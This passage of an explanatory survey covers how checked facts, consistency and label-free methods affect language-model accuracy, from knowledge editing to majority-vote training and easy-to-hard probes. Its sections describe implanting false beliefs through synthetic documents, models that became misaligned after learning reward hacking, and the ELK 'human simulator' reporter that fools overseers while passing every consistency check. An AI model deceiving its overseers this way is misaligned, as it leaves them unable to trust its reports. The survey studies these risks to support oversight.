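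Suppose the model gives a 60% probability to the seed, "The library opened in 1905". It gives 30% to an implication, "The library opened in the twentieth century", and 80% to a contradiction, "The library lent books in 1894". If the seed is true, the only consistent assignment of truth values scores 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036. If the seed is false, the best assignment scores 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224. The method therefore rejects the seed and trains the model on the claim about 1894.

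If the historian has verified the 1905 date, she fixes the seed as true. The method must then label the implication true and the contradiction false, even if the model assigns those labels a very low probability. If her check was wrong, the method trains the model on the error and its consequences.

A theorem in the paper suggests why verified seeds should help. In a simplified version of the method, if the seeds are right with probability at least *p*, training improves an answer when seeing a correct seed multiplies the chance of getting that answer right by at least 1/*p*, on average. The multiplier has to be at least 1.25 if seeds are right 80% of the time, while any increase is enough if they are always right.

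The benefit of verification was hard to isolate. On a test of judging factual claims, Llama-2-7B scored 71.7% with a few examples in the prompt. Unsupervised deductive closure training, which used statements the model had generated itself, raised this to 83.5%, or to 77.5% without the consistency step. Seeded from 20 checked claims, the method scored 80.6%, compared with 77.2% for ordinary fine-tuning, a difference smaller than the reported margin of error. But this version generated only 40 training statements, while the unsupervised version generated 586. Combining the two sets gave 84.9%.

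The method made a larger difference when the researchers added new facts and treated them as true:

| Test | Fine-tuning on the facts | Best deductive closure version |
|---|---|---|
| Chained questions, 10 new facts | 0.7% | 41.7% |
| Chained questions, 1,000 new facts | 4.1% | 15.4% |
| Naming a parent's child after learning the child's parent | 2.2% | 48.3% |
| Naming a person from a description, in reverse | 3.7% | 10.7% |
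| Describing a named person, in reverse | 3.0% | 15.7% |

In every row, most answers were still wrong. The method generated only one layer of consequences, and the same model wrote them and judged whether they followed.

### Teaching an editor to spread facts

*PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) builds on MEND, an editing method that uses a second network to modify the gradient before applying it to the language model. MEND trains this network so that the edited model can answer rephrased questions about a new fact, whereas PropMEND trains it so that the model can answer questions about the fact's consequences, such as what year the prime minister was born when the new fact is who the prime minister is.

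The researchers noticed that 31.9% of the follow-up questions in their RippleEdits test set had answers that appeared in the taught sentence, so a model could get them right by copying. They separated these from the other questions about consequences and tested a model with about a billion weights:

| How the model got the fact | Answer appears in the fact | Answer does not appear |
|---|---|---|
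| It didn't | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 76.0% | 7.8% |
| MEMIT, better version | 22.5% | 12.7% |
| MEND, standard version | 64.5% | 8.2% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% |
| In the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% |

Fine-tuning greatly improved the answers that the model could copy but slightly worsened the others. Some questions concerned obscure facts that the model had never learned, which limited every method.

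Liu and colleagues therefore built a second test around well-known entities. PropMEND scored 64.0% on entities and relations of the kind used to train the editor, but only 17.7% when both were new. A much larger editor with more training data scored 98.5% on the familiar kind. It also raised the score from 34.7% to 42.2% when only the entities were new, and from 33.3% to 42.9% when only the relations were new, but it scored just 17.8% when both were new. With the fact in the prompt, the model scored 51.9% on questions where both were new.

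### Why the second step fails

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) examined where models fail on questions that combine a newly taught fact with one they already know. For example, a model learns that a woman is now a citizen of Japan and is then asked for the head of state of her country. In tests on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the fine-tuned models recalled the new facts at least 97% of the time, and the original models knew 86% to 91% of the second facts, such as who Japan's head of state is. Yet without written reasoning, the fine-tuned models correctly answered only about 30% of the questions that combined the two. The original models had correctly answered 51% to 55% of the same questions when they relied on the old facts.

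Many of the wrong answers named the new country. Shi argues that fine-tuning teaches the model to output "Japan", while its middle layers still represent "her country" as the old one. To test this, he replaced the activations at that phrase with those the original model produces when it reads about Japan. For one model, accuracy had been between 21% and 28%, depending on the training method, and the replacement raised it to about 55%. The second step therefore still worked when it received the right input.

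His remedy, LEGIBLE, adds a term to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h - e \rVert^2}{\lVert e \rVert^2}$$

Here *h* is the activation at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and *e* is the original model's activation for "Japan" at the same layer. Minimizing this term moves the phrase's activation closer to the one for "Japan" before later layers use it. The three models then answered 62% to 71% of the questions, although the training included no chained questions. These results come from a single-author preprint, but *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also found that lower layers can represent the linking entity correctly while upper layers fail to reason from it.

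### How deeply do implanted facts go?

Training on synthetic documents has wider effects because it gives the model much more to learn from. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) began with a detailed description of a world where a false claim is true, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. They had a language model write 40,000 documents set in that world, then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on those documents mixed with ordinary web text.

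They then gave the model tasks that depended on the claim only indirectly, such as programming a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on the documents often relied on the false claim, as did models that had it in the prompt. Models edited with AlphaEdit, a newer method of changing weights directly, mostly did not rely on it. When another model argued against the claim, prompted models often abandoned it, while the models trained on documents usually kept it.

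With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using more kinds of document barely changed direct answers but greatly improved indirect ones. The descriptions of the invented worlds included possible implications, so the model learned some of the consequences directly from the documents.

Claims that contradicted basic knowledge spread less reliably. One model used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but could still identify the law as false when asked to criticize a text about it. Jose and Stastny (2026) found a similar limit in *Shallow Beliefs*. Their documents presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable. The models came to describe it favorably, but still became broadly misaligned after learning to do it. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can predictably add new associations but do not easily override existing ones.

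Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model to accept any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. On simple questions about facts not used in training, the original model treated the fact as its own knowledge 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The trained model gave in to challenges more easily than models trained on documents about a single fact, but it was better at telling real entities from invented ones.

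### Which consequences are correct?

Every test of spread needs a correct answer for each consequence of an edit, and some consequences don't have one. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) question whether language models have beliefs to edit. They also argue that many consequences of an edit may be unknown, and that some common test claims are too imprecise to have definite consequences. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of a year might change, or some other mechanism might keep it the same. Slocum and colleagues had to choose an answer when they described their invented world. As in the historian's conflict over the toll house, logic alone doesn't determine which other beliefs should change.

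This objection doesn't explain most of the failures. If Karen is Jennifer's mother, Jennifer is certainly Karen's child, and models failed that test too. Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, used explicit rules to determine what followed from each edit, and still found a gap of up to 24% between edited facts and their consequences. The objection is also weaker for verified facts than for the deliberately false ones in many benchmarks, because someone can check the consequences of a true fact against the real world, although this may take more archival research.

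### When does a verified fact correct its neighbors?

Teaching a model a fact can also spoil answers that should stay the same. Shi tested the models on the edited relation for other subjects, such as other people's citizenship, using only questions that the original models had answered correctly. The models still answered 26% to 42% of these questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning, and 46% to 66% with LEGIBLE. A historian who teaches a model one bridge's opening date could therefore cause it to give wrong dates for other bridges that it previously got right.

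Verifying a fact doesn't make it spread further either. Slocum and colleagues varied whether their documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none, and this hardly changed how much the models accepted the claims. Verification helps only by determining what goes into the training data, and a plausible false claim can spread just as widely.

Training a model on a bare statement of a verified fact therefore doesn't reliably correct its answers about related facts. Training on written consequences or varied documents corrects more of them, and LEGIBLE suggests that changing how the model represents the fact can also help. For a few facts, a supervisor can avoid much of the risk by putting them in the prompt and letting the model write out its reasoning. If she needs to change the weights, she should keep some consequences out of the training data, then test the model on those and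 on related facts that should not have changed.

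## Do a few checked answers plus consistency make language models more accurate?

A supervisor who teaches a model one fact at a time will correct only a few of its answers. She could instead check a sample of its answers to one kind of question, such as whether a solution to a math problem is correct, and rely on consistency to improve the rest. Researchers test this on questions whose answers they know but mostly withhold from the model. They can measure what consistency and checked answers each contribute by training one model on consistency alone, another on a few checked answers, and a third on both.

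### Repairing answers with a solver

Early systems such as BeliefBank, ConCoRD and REFLEX use a constraint solver to repair a model's answers after it has given them. The solver looks for the set of answers that best fits the probability the model gives each claim and the relations between claims. Deductive closure training takes a similar step before it fine-tunes a model.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 90% to "The bridge opened in 1894" and 60% to "The bridge opened in 1905", so it accepts both. At most one can be true, so the solver keeps the more probable claim, 1894, and rejects the other. The answers are now consistent, but the number of correct answers rises from one to two if the bridge opened in 1894 and falls from one to zero if it opened in 1905.

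A solver can guarantee that a model's answers are consistent, but this improves accuracy only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right. Accuracy doesn't depend on the model's confidence for claims that follow from a checked answer through the consistency constraints.

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, recently tested this idea by repeatedly repairing a batch of a model's answers and then fine-tuning the model on them. On two of three tasks, the resulting model was almost as accurate as one fine-tuned on true labels.

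### Labels that predict one another

Wen and colleagues' method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), is a form of *unsupervised elicitation*, which means getting accurate answers from a model without giving it any checked ones. It starts with a pretrained model that has had no further training as an assistant. The model has to label a set of claims true or false, and ICM searches for the labels *D* with the highest score:

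$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labeled claims}) - I(D)$$

Here *x*ᵢ is a claim and *y*ᵢ is its label. For each claim, the method shows the model all the other claims with their labels and records the probability the model assigns to this claim's label. The sum measures *mutual predictability*. It is high when the labels follow a rule the model can detect, such as marking correct arithmetic as true, and low when they are random.

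Labeling every claim "true" would also be highly predictable, so *I*(*D*) penalizes contradictions, such as accepting two different answers to one math problem or ranking each of two responses above the other.

There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim, or one that already has a label, and give it the label the model finds most probable in view of the others.
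3. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent way of labeling the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if *U* rises. If *U* falls by an amount Δ, keep the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$.
5. Lower *T* slightly and return to step 2.

Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start. With the published settings, *T* falls from 10 to about 1.3 by the thousandth round, so the chance of keeping a change that lowers *U* by 10 drops from 37% to 0.04%.

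Wen and colleagues found that without step 3, many contradictions remained. The weights are probably the reason. With α starting at 50 and *I*(*D*) counting each contradictory pair twice, a contradiction is penalized no more heavily than a 4% fall in the probability of a single label.

They then fine-tuned models on the labels and tested them on new questions. The last column of this table shows the results of training on true labels, except for helpfulness, where each training label was one person's judgment:

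| Task | CCS probe | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM | True or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this math solution correct? | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this claim true or a common misconception? | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | Not tested | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% |

ICM came within about a point of true labels on all three tasks that had them, and it beat individual human judgments on the fourth. But it failed on the poems about the sun, because a preference that the model has no reason to consider doesn't make the labels any more predictable.

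The paper's claims about training assistants have become more modest. In the version Anthropic first published, an assistant built from Claude 3.5 Haiku with ICM labels won 60% of comparisons against one built with human labels. The revised version uses the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, and the two assistants score about the same on average. The one trained without human labels does better on chat and safety and worse on math and code.

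### Which part of the method matters?

Shrivastava and colleagues tested the parts of ICM to find out what made it work. For each part, they measured how much it closed the gap between a pretrained model with no examples in its prompt and one with many correctly labeled examples.

Examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap, depending on the task. Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, so this part of the gain must come from showing the model what the task looks like. On the task of comparing responses, a single randomly labeled example brought the model within one percentage point of its accuracy with true labels. On the math problems, the model reached about 61% accuracy with random labels, compared with 68% with true ones.

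*Bootstrapping* supplied much of the rest. Here the model labels some claims, and those labels become the examples in its next prompt. Two rounds of bootstrapping, combined with a rule that repairs contradictions, closed 83% to 100% of the gap, about as much as ICM. It also took far less computing. ICM took hours to label 256 claims with a 70-billion-weight model on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

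Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability the most important part of ICM. The success of bootstrapping shows that a method doesn't need to search for the most predictable set of labels. It doesn't refute their view, however, because labels that a model chooses after seeing earlier ones tend to be predictable from them.

Two other findings from Shrivastava and colleagues weaken the evidence for ICM. On the test of misconceptions, the consistency rule used checked information, although the method was supposed to use none. The rule required answers to the same question to have the same label whenever their *true* labels matched. For example, the answers to a question about the biggest European city that isn't a capital were London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, all counted as false. The rule gave all four the same label, so a model that could reject London would also be right about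 the other three.

The researchers also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the published code and settings, the accuracy of its labels for comparing responses rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They point out that nobody could know to stop at the peak without a set of true labels. A few anchors would be enough to detect the drop. A supervisor who checked 50 labels at random would expect about 38 to be right at the peak and 23 at the end.

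The arrangement of errors matters as well as their number. Wen and colleagues found that ICM's labels worked substantially better as examples in a prompt than equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) found the same for predicting the opinions of different groups. Coherent labels probably help because the model can recognize the rule behind them, but a coherent set of wrong labels would convey a wrong rule just as clearly. In the 2026 study, ICM's labels greatly improved predictions of opinion in Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Nigeria and Russia, and made predictions for Brazil worse.

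### Rewarding the majority answer

Math problems also allow *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes several solutions to a problem and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Normally, a solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches a checked answer and 0 otherwise. A method called TTRL does without checked answers by rewarding the solutions that reach the model's most common answer. This majority answer is a *pseudo-label*, a model's answer that training treats as if someone had checked it.

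A common training method, GRPO, turns the rewards into *advantages*:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here *r*ⱼ is the reward for solution *j*, and $\bar{r}$ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the right answer is 40, and the model answers 42 five times and 40 three times. If the checked answer is used as the label, each 40 gets an advantage of +1.29 and each 42 gets −0.77. Using the majority answer as a pseudo-label reverses the signs, giving each 40 −1.29 and each 42 +0.77, so training pushes the model toward 42 and away from 40.

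This also makes the next vote worse. If the model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, the wrong answer wins 59% of votes among eight solutions, the right answer wins 17%, and the rest are ties. Once training has raised the wrong answer's share to 80%, it wins 94% of votes and the right answer wins 1%. The same feedback helps when the right answer starts out more common, so majority training can raise average accuracy while making the model more confident in many of its mistakes.

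Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, traced the collapse to these wrong pseudo-labels. They trained models on true labels, on majority answers, and on majority answers with the wrong ones removed. The models trained on all the majority answers improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly, and the accuracy of their pseudo-labels was already falling before the sharp decline. Removing the wrong pseudo-labels kept training stable, but doing this in practice requires knowing which ones are wrong.

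### Adding a thousand checked answers

The obvious remedy is to reward the model for correct answers on checked problems and for majority answers on the rest. *TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports little benefit from this. Training on 1,000 checked problems alone gave an average score of 39.4% on six math tests. Adding 3,000 unchecked problems lowered the average to 39.2% when the reward was based on the majority answer, and raised it to 40.0% with the most successful reward. The checked answers corrected the model on their own problems but did not help identify wrong majority answers on the others.

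TraPO uses the checked problems for that purpose too. It assumes that if a pseudo-label is right, the model's progress on that problem should resemble its progress on the checked ones. The method has four steps:

1. Train on the checked problems alone for a while. After each round, record the share of correct solutions to each problem.
2. For each unchecked problem, record the share of solutions that agree with the majority answer. Over several rounds, these shares form a trajectory.
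3. Compare each trajectory with the average trajectory of the trusted problems, which at first are just the checked ones.
4. Train on the unchecked problems with the most similar trajectories, using their majority answers, and add their trajectories to the trusted set.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two trajectories, *u* and *v*:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_t u_t v_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t u_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t v_t^2}}$$

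Suppose the average on trusted problems rises from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6. An unchecked problem that goes from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7 has a similarity of 0.997 to that average, while one that falls from 0.6 to 0.4 to 0.2 has a similarity of 0.71. A problem that stays at 0.9 has a similarity of 0.93, so TraPO may skip a problem that the model could solve from the start. It could also accept a wrong answer that gains support at the usual rate.

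Yang and colleagues report these averages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Training problems | Average on six math tests |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0% |
| 45,000 unchecked, best label-free method | 38.3% |
| 1,000 checked | 39.4% |
| 1,000 checked and 3,000 unchecked, with TraPO | 42.6% |
| 4,000 checked | 43.1% |
| 4,000 checked and 12,000 unchecked, with TraPO | 45.6% |
| 45,000 checked | 45.5% |

Most of the improvement required no checked answers, since rewarding the model's own confidence doubled its score. Training on 1,000 checked problems still worked slightly better than training on 45,000 unchecked ones, and combining the two kinds worked better than using either alone. Using TraPO to add 3,000 unchecked problems to the 1,000 checked ones raised the score by 3.2 points. Adding 3,000 checked problems instead would have raised it by 3.7, so the selected pseudo-labels provided most of the benefit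 of checking.

According to the paper's abstract, TraPO with 4,000 checked problems beats full supervision with 45,000 "on all benchmarks", but the paper's results don't support this. The averages differ by 0.1 points, and TraPO is behind on two of the six math tests and level on a third. A fairer summary is that TraPO matched full supervision with about a tenth of the checked answers, which is still a large reduction.

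Even that advantage may not carry over to other models and data. In *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers retested TraPO with Qwen3-8B-Base on harder problems, a tenth of them checked. TraPO scored 43.8%, only 0.6 points above mixing the two rewards. About 82% of the pseudo-labels it selected were correct, but it selected only 12.3% of the correct ones available.

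### Finding correct answers inside the model

GeoMin uses the checked problems to learn how the model's activations differ between correct and incorrect solutions. It takes the activations at the end of each solution and keeps only their direction, *z*. For each layer of the model, it then describes the directions of correct solutions with a probability density, and does the same for incorrect ones:

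$$f(z) = C\, e^{\kappa\, \mu \cdot z}$$

Here μ is the average direction of the group, κ is larger when the directions are more tightly bunched, and *C* makes the total probability 1. GeoMin treats a majority answer as reliable if the solutions that reached it point in the typical direction of correct solutions and the rest point in the typical direction of incorrect ones. Contrast-consistent search also looked for truth in the activations, but consistency couldn't determine which side was true. GeoMin's checked answers provide examples of both correct and incorrect solutions.

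With 10% of the problems checked, GeoMin scored 47.9%, compared with 46.7% for ordinary training with every problem checked and 42.7% for majority training with none. It selected 88.5% of the correct pseudo-labels, and 89.5% of the pseudo-labels it selected were correct. With 1% of the problems checked, it scored 44.2%.

Most of this gain comes from the checked problems. GeoMin first trains only on these, giving extra weight to those where correct and incorrect solutions are hard to tell apart, and then adds the unchecked problems in a second stage. When Zhu and colleagues left out the second stage, the score fell by just 1.7 points, to 46.2%. That is close to the score from ordinary training on ten times as many checked answers, so how a method uses its anchors can matter more than how far it extends them. Leaving out the first stage instead lowered the score by 3.7 points, because the activations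 don't clearly separate correct from incorrect solutions until training has begun.

### Which answers should she check?

TraPO and GeoMin take the checked problems as given, but a supervisor can often choose which problems to check. Wang and colleagues value a check by how much it would change the training signal. They measure this change as the distance ‖*A* − *Ã*‖, where *A* is the list of advantages with the true answer and *Ã* is the list with the majority answer.

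In the example where 42 beats 40 by five votes to three, the distance is 5.7 if 40 is right and zero if 42 is right. If neither is right, every true reward is 0, so every true advantage is too, and the distance is 2.8. In that case, a check removes a harmful signal but can't replace it with a useful one. Checking is therefore most valuable on problems where the model often finds the right answer but a wrong answer gets more votes.

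Nobody can calculate this distance before checking the answer, so Wang and colleagues built a method, CARE, that predicts it. One small classifier estimates whether each majority answer is right, using the model's activations, the length of its solutions and the spread of its answers. CARE keeps the majority answers that look most reliable. For the remaining problems, a second classifier estimates the value of checking each answer. CARE requests answers to the problems with the highest estimates, up to 20% of all problems, and discards the rest. Each new answer also helps train the classifiers.

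The results, averaged over six math tests, show how little a random choice achieved:

| How Qwen3 learned | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority answers only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Random 20% checked, majority answers for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Most valuable 20% checked, majority answers for the rest | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
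| CARE, with 20% checked | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All checked | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Checking a random fifth of the answers added almost nothing to majority training and slightly hurt two of the three models, while CARE added 2.5 to 7.1 points. Better choices of which answers to check explain only part of that gain. The method in the fourth row chooses checks by their exact value, which CARE can only estimate, but it still does worse than CARE because it keeps every remaining majority answer, right or wrong. The other methods improved when Wang and colleagues dropped the unchecked problems entirely, since anchors can't make up for a large number of wrong pseudo-labels in the training data.

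*DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for this kind of training, chooses which problems to check before training begins. One of its procedures ranks the problems by the model's uncertainty and checks a few at intervals along the ranking to learn how uncertainty relates to accuracy. It then discards the easiest problems, uses majority answers for the middle ones and asks people to check the most uncertain. The most uncertain problems may include some that the model never solves, and checking those is worth less by CARE's measure.

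### Does the model learn anything new?

Much of the improvement in these experiments comes from making better use of what the model could already do. Majority training and GRPO with checked answers can both reward only answers that the model produces. In GRPO, if none of the model's solutions to a problem are correct, none get a positive advantage. The checks determine which of the model's answers training favors. Wen and colleagues cite research in which pretrained models, given enough attempts at each problem, solved at least as many problems as models that had gone through this kind of training.

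The improvement on the blog posts may be smaller than it looks. Wen and colleagues found that an untrained model was right about 65% of the time, but Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75% on the same task. Shrivastava's group suspects that the prompt format explains some of the difference. Their version left little room for any method to improve accuracy.

More checked answers seem to teach models something that consistency can't. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on true labels gained about ten percentage points. The label-free methods gained much less, and some collapsed to between 50% and 55%. Wen and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained Claude 4 Sonnet to judge responses. ICM with 5,000 unlabeled pairs did better than 512 human labels by 6%, but 5,000 human labels did better than ICM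 on average. On two difficult question sets where most of the other trained judges were close to guessing, the model trained on those 5,000 labels was right 66% of the time.

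## Can facts people can check support answers they cannot?

The researchers who tested GeoMin and CARE knew the answer to every problem they used, so they could treat any of the answers as checked. The supervisor of a very capable model can check only the questions people can answer, but she needs the model most for the rest. Her anchors are therefore not a random sample of the claims she wants to rely on, so the guarantees from random checks don't cover those claims. She has to hope for *easy-to-hard generalization*, in which a model trained on easy questions with checked answers also becomes accurate on hard ones.

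### Two reporters that pass every check

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the system follows a given plan. The system then carries out plans whose forecasts look good to people. But a plan that lets a thief swap the diamond for a fake can look just as good as one that stops him. The predictor has to take the theft into account to forecast the picture correctly, so a human supervisor trains a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" She trains it on simple scenes in which people can be sure of the answer.

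This training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* puts into words what the predictor has calculated about the diamond. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe. They give the same answers in every scene people understand. If a thief fakes the picture well enough, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

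Both reporters are right on every easy question, so each check has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the supervisor can't tell which reporter she has even after a million checks. Mistakes in her labels make the problem worse, because the simulator reproduces them and the translator doesn't, so training favors the simulator. ARC, the research group that published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a person's.

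Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that ordinary training would produce the translator, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on. But they want a method that works even in the worst case, so one side proposes a method, the other looks for any possible situation in which it would fail, and they start again. Such a counterexample proves that a method can fail, but is little evidence of how often it would.

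### Penalties for simulating people

Since the two reporters give the same answers in training, Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty on how the simulator reaches them. Each of their first four proposals has a counterexample:

| What training penalizes | Why the translator might win | How it could still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs a dictionary between two sets of concepts, but no full model of a person | The dictionary grows with the predictor, while the model of a person doesn't |
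| Computation | It can look up what the predictor has already calculated | Looking things up in a huge predictor may cost more than simulating a person |
| Using late steps of the prediction | It can answer before the predictor has worked out what the camera will show | What people will believe may become clear before the truth does |
| Working with many predictors | Its dictionary fits only one predictor | A simulator can memorize that predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |

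In the third counterexample, a careful thief tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, the predictor can't yet predict whether he will steal it, but it can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter under pressure to answer early could base its answer on that prediction.

The fifth proposal is to check whether answers are consistent across different scenes. Suppose two scenes are almost identical, with a fake picture in front of the camera in both, but in one the picture has visibly torn. A simulator that treats each scene separately will report tampering where the picture is torn and deny it in the other scene, and a person who compares the answers may become suspicious. To avoid this, the simulator would have to keep its answers consistent across every scene that people might compare, without knowing which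 ones they will choose. This could take so much computation that answering honestly would take less.

The counterexample is a reporter that learns to appear consistent under any check people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency would be enough to determine the truth. The strategy may also be easy to implement, because its difficulty depends mainly on how people reason, even when the predictor is very complicated. They describe this argument as far from conclusive, and think some consistency check might still give the translator a large advantage. Christiano put the chance that the worst-case problem has a solution at perhaps 50%.

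Comparing scenes still helps where people can supply a sound relation between them. If the tear makes no difference to whether the diamond is there, the two scenes must have the same answer, so people can check the easy scene and apply its answer to the hard one. A false report can go undetected only in scenes that people can't connect to an easy one in this way.

### Easy labels, no labels and both

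Canavan and colleagues tested easy-to-hard methods, label-free methods and combinations of the two on Llama 3.1 models, which had to answer without writing out their reasoning. They trained a probe on the model's activations for easy, labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to much harder material. The label-free methods included contrast-consistent search (CCS), bootstrapped prompts, and a probe that follows the direction in which the activations for "true" and "false" versions of a claim differ most. The researchers added three difficulties to the tests that they expect real supervisors to face.

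First, they added misleading features. The models had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a math problem, and the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed the accuracy of most methods by less than five points, and a different verb tense by less than two, so the effect depended on how salient the feature was to the model.

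Some material already has such features. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The same was true of the probe trained on comparisons of numbers. Those comparisons have no political leaning, so training on their easy labels could not have taught the probe to ignore political leaning.

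The second difficulty was unbalanced training data. A supervisor looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless examples, but CCS was designed for a balanced mixture. When the unlabeled math solutions were all correct, CCS did significantly worse than with a balanced set. When they were all wrong, it did about as well or better, which surprised the researchers. They also tested sequences of ten computer commands, where some sequences downloaded and ran dummy malware. With training data that was 99% or 100% safe, no method that used this data scored above 0.75 on AUROC, which here is the chance of ranking a safe sequence above a malicious one.

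The third difficulty was questions without a correct answer. The researchers mixed math solutions with normative political claims, such as how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give very high or low truth scores to the math and intermediate ones to the politics. They measured this with

$$R = \frac{\tfrac12 V_M}{\tfrac12 V_M + \tfrac12 V_P + \tfrac14(\mu_M - \mu_P)^2}$$

where *V* is the variance of the scores, μ is their average, and *M* and *P* stand for math and politics. *R* is 50% if the two sets of scores look the same, and it approaches 100% if the political scores cluster around the average math score. Every easy-to-hard and label-free method scored below 60%, even though some ranked the math solutions well. If the averages are equal, 60% means that the political scores have two-thirds as much variance as the math scores. A supervisor who accepted only confident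 answers would therefore have accepted many claims that have no correct answer.

Combining the two kinds of method helped in some cases. One combination trained a probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together. Another weighted up to 256 directions in the activations in proportion to $e^{(a-0.5)/0.1}$, where *a* is a direction's AUROC on the easy labels, so a direction that scores 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one that scores 0.5. This resembles semi-verified learning, which uses a few verified data points to choose from a list of candidates derived from unverified data. Only ensembles of the directions in which the "true" and "false" versions differed most tracked accuracy more than political leaning. But the version weighted by easy labels ranked the math solutions less well in the test with normative claims, and no combination worked reliably in all three tests.

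### Where easy labels did carry over

The test with computer commands also produced the best evidence for easy-to-hard generalization. With the 70-billion-weight model, the probe trained only on comparisons of numbers reached an AUROC of 0.87 at detecting malicious sequences, well above every method that learned from the unbalanced data. It needed no examples of computer commands, so the shortage of malicious ones couldn't affect it. The same approach reached only 0.67 with the 8-billion-weight model. Larger models may represent truth in a more general way, but two models are too few to establish that.

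Canavan and colleagues also cite earlier successes, including a 2025 finding that truth probes trained on simple statements worked on harder multiple-choice questions. These results are encouraging evidence that labels can carry over to harder or different material, but researchers already knew the answers to the questions. The results therefore don't show what happens when a model has an answer that no person would accept, which is the case that separates the translator from the simulator. The experiments also left out fine-tuning, so stronger training methods could still produce better results.

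### Do spot checks and agreement help each other?

A supervisor might supplement her checks by asking several models the same question and rewarding those that agree. Researchers have long studied such rewards for people under the name *peer prediction*. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, found that adding these rewards can increase the number of spot checks needed.

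Suppose students grade one another's essays as good or bad, and a teaching assistant checks a share *p* of the grades. A student who reads an essay carefully grades it correctly 90% of the time, but the effort is as unwelcome as losing 0.1 points. A careless student looks only at the formatting, which takes no effort and leads to the right grade half the time. Every student who looks at an essay's formatting gets the same impression of it. A student earns one point for each checked grade that is right.

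If unchecked grades earn a fixed amount, careful reading gains 0.4 points on each checked grade. When the assistant checks a fraction *p* of the grades, careful reading is worth the effort if 0.4*p* exceeds 0.1, so the assistant has to check slightly more than 25% of them.

Now suppose an unchecked grade earns a point if it matches another student's. Careful students agree 82% of the time, because they are either both right or both wrong, while careless students always agree. For careful reading to pay better for the whole class, the assistant needs

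$$0.9p + 0.82(1-p) - 0.1 > 0.5p + (1-p)$$

This requires checking more than 48% of the grades, almost twice as many as before. Even with no checks, a student in a careful class would lose by becoming careless. But a class of only careless students is also stable, and its members earn more.

Gao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They show that adding peer prediction never reduces the checking needed to make careful work the best outcome for the group if the careless outcome is stable and pays everyone at least as well as the careful one when effort is free and nobody checks anything. They also show that when everyone shares a free signal, this condition holds for every peer-prediction method they knew of that doesn't require advance knowledge of how people's reports are related.

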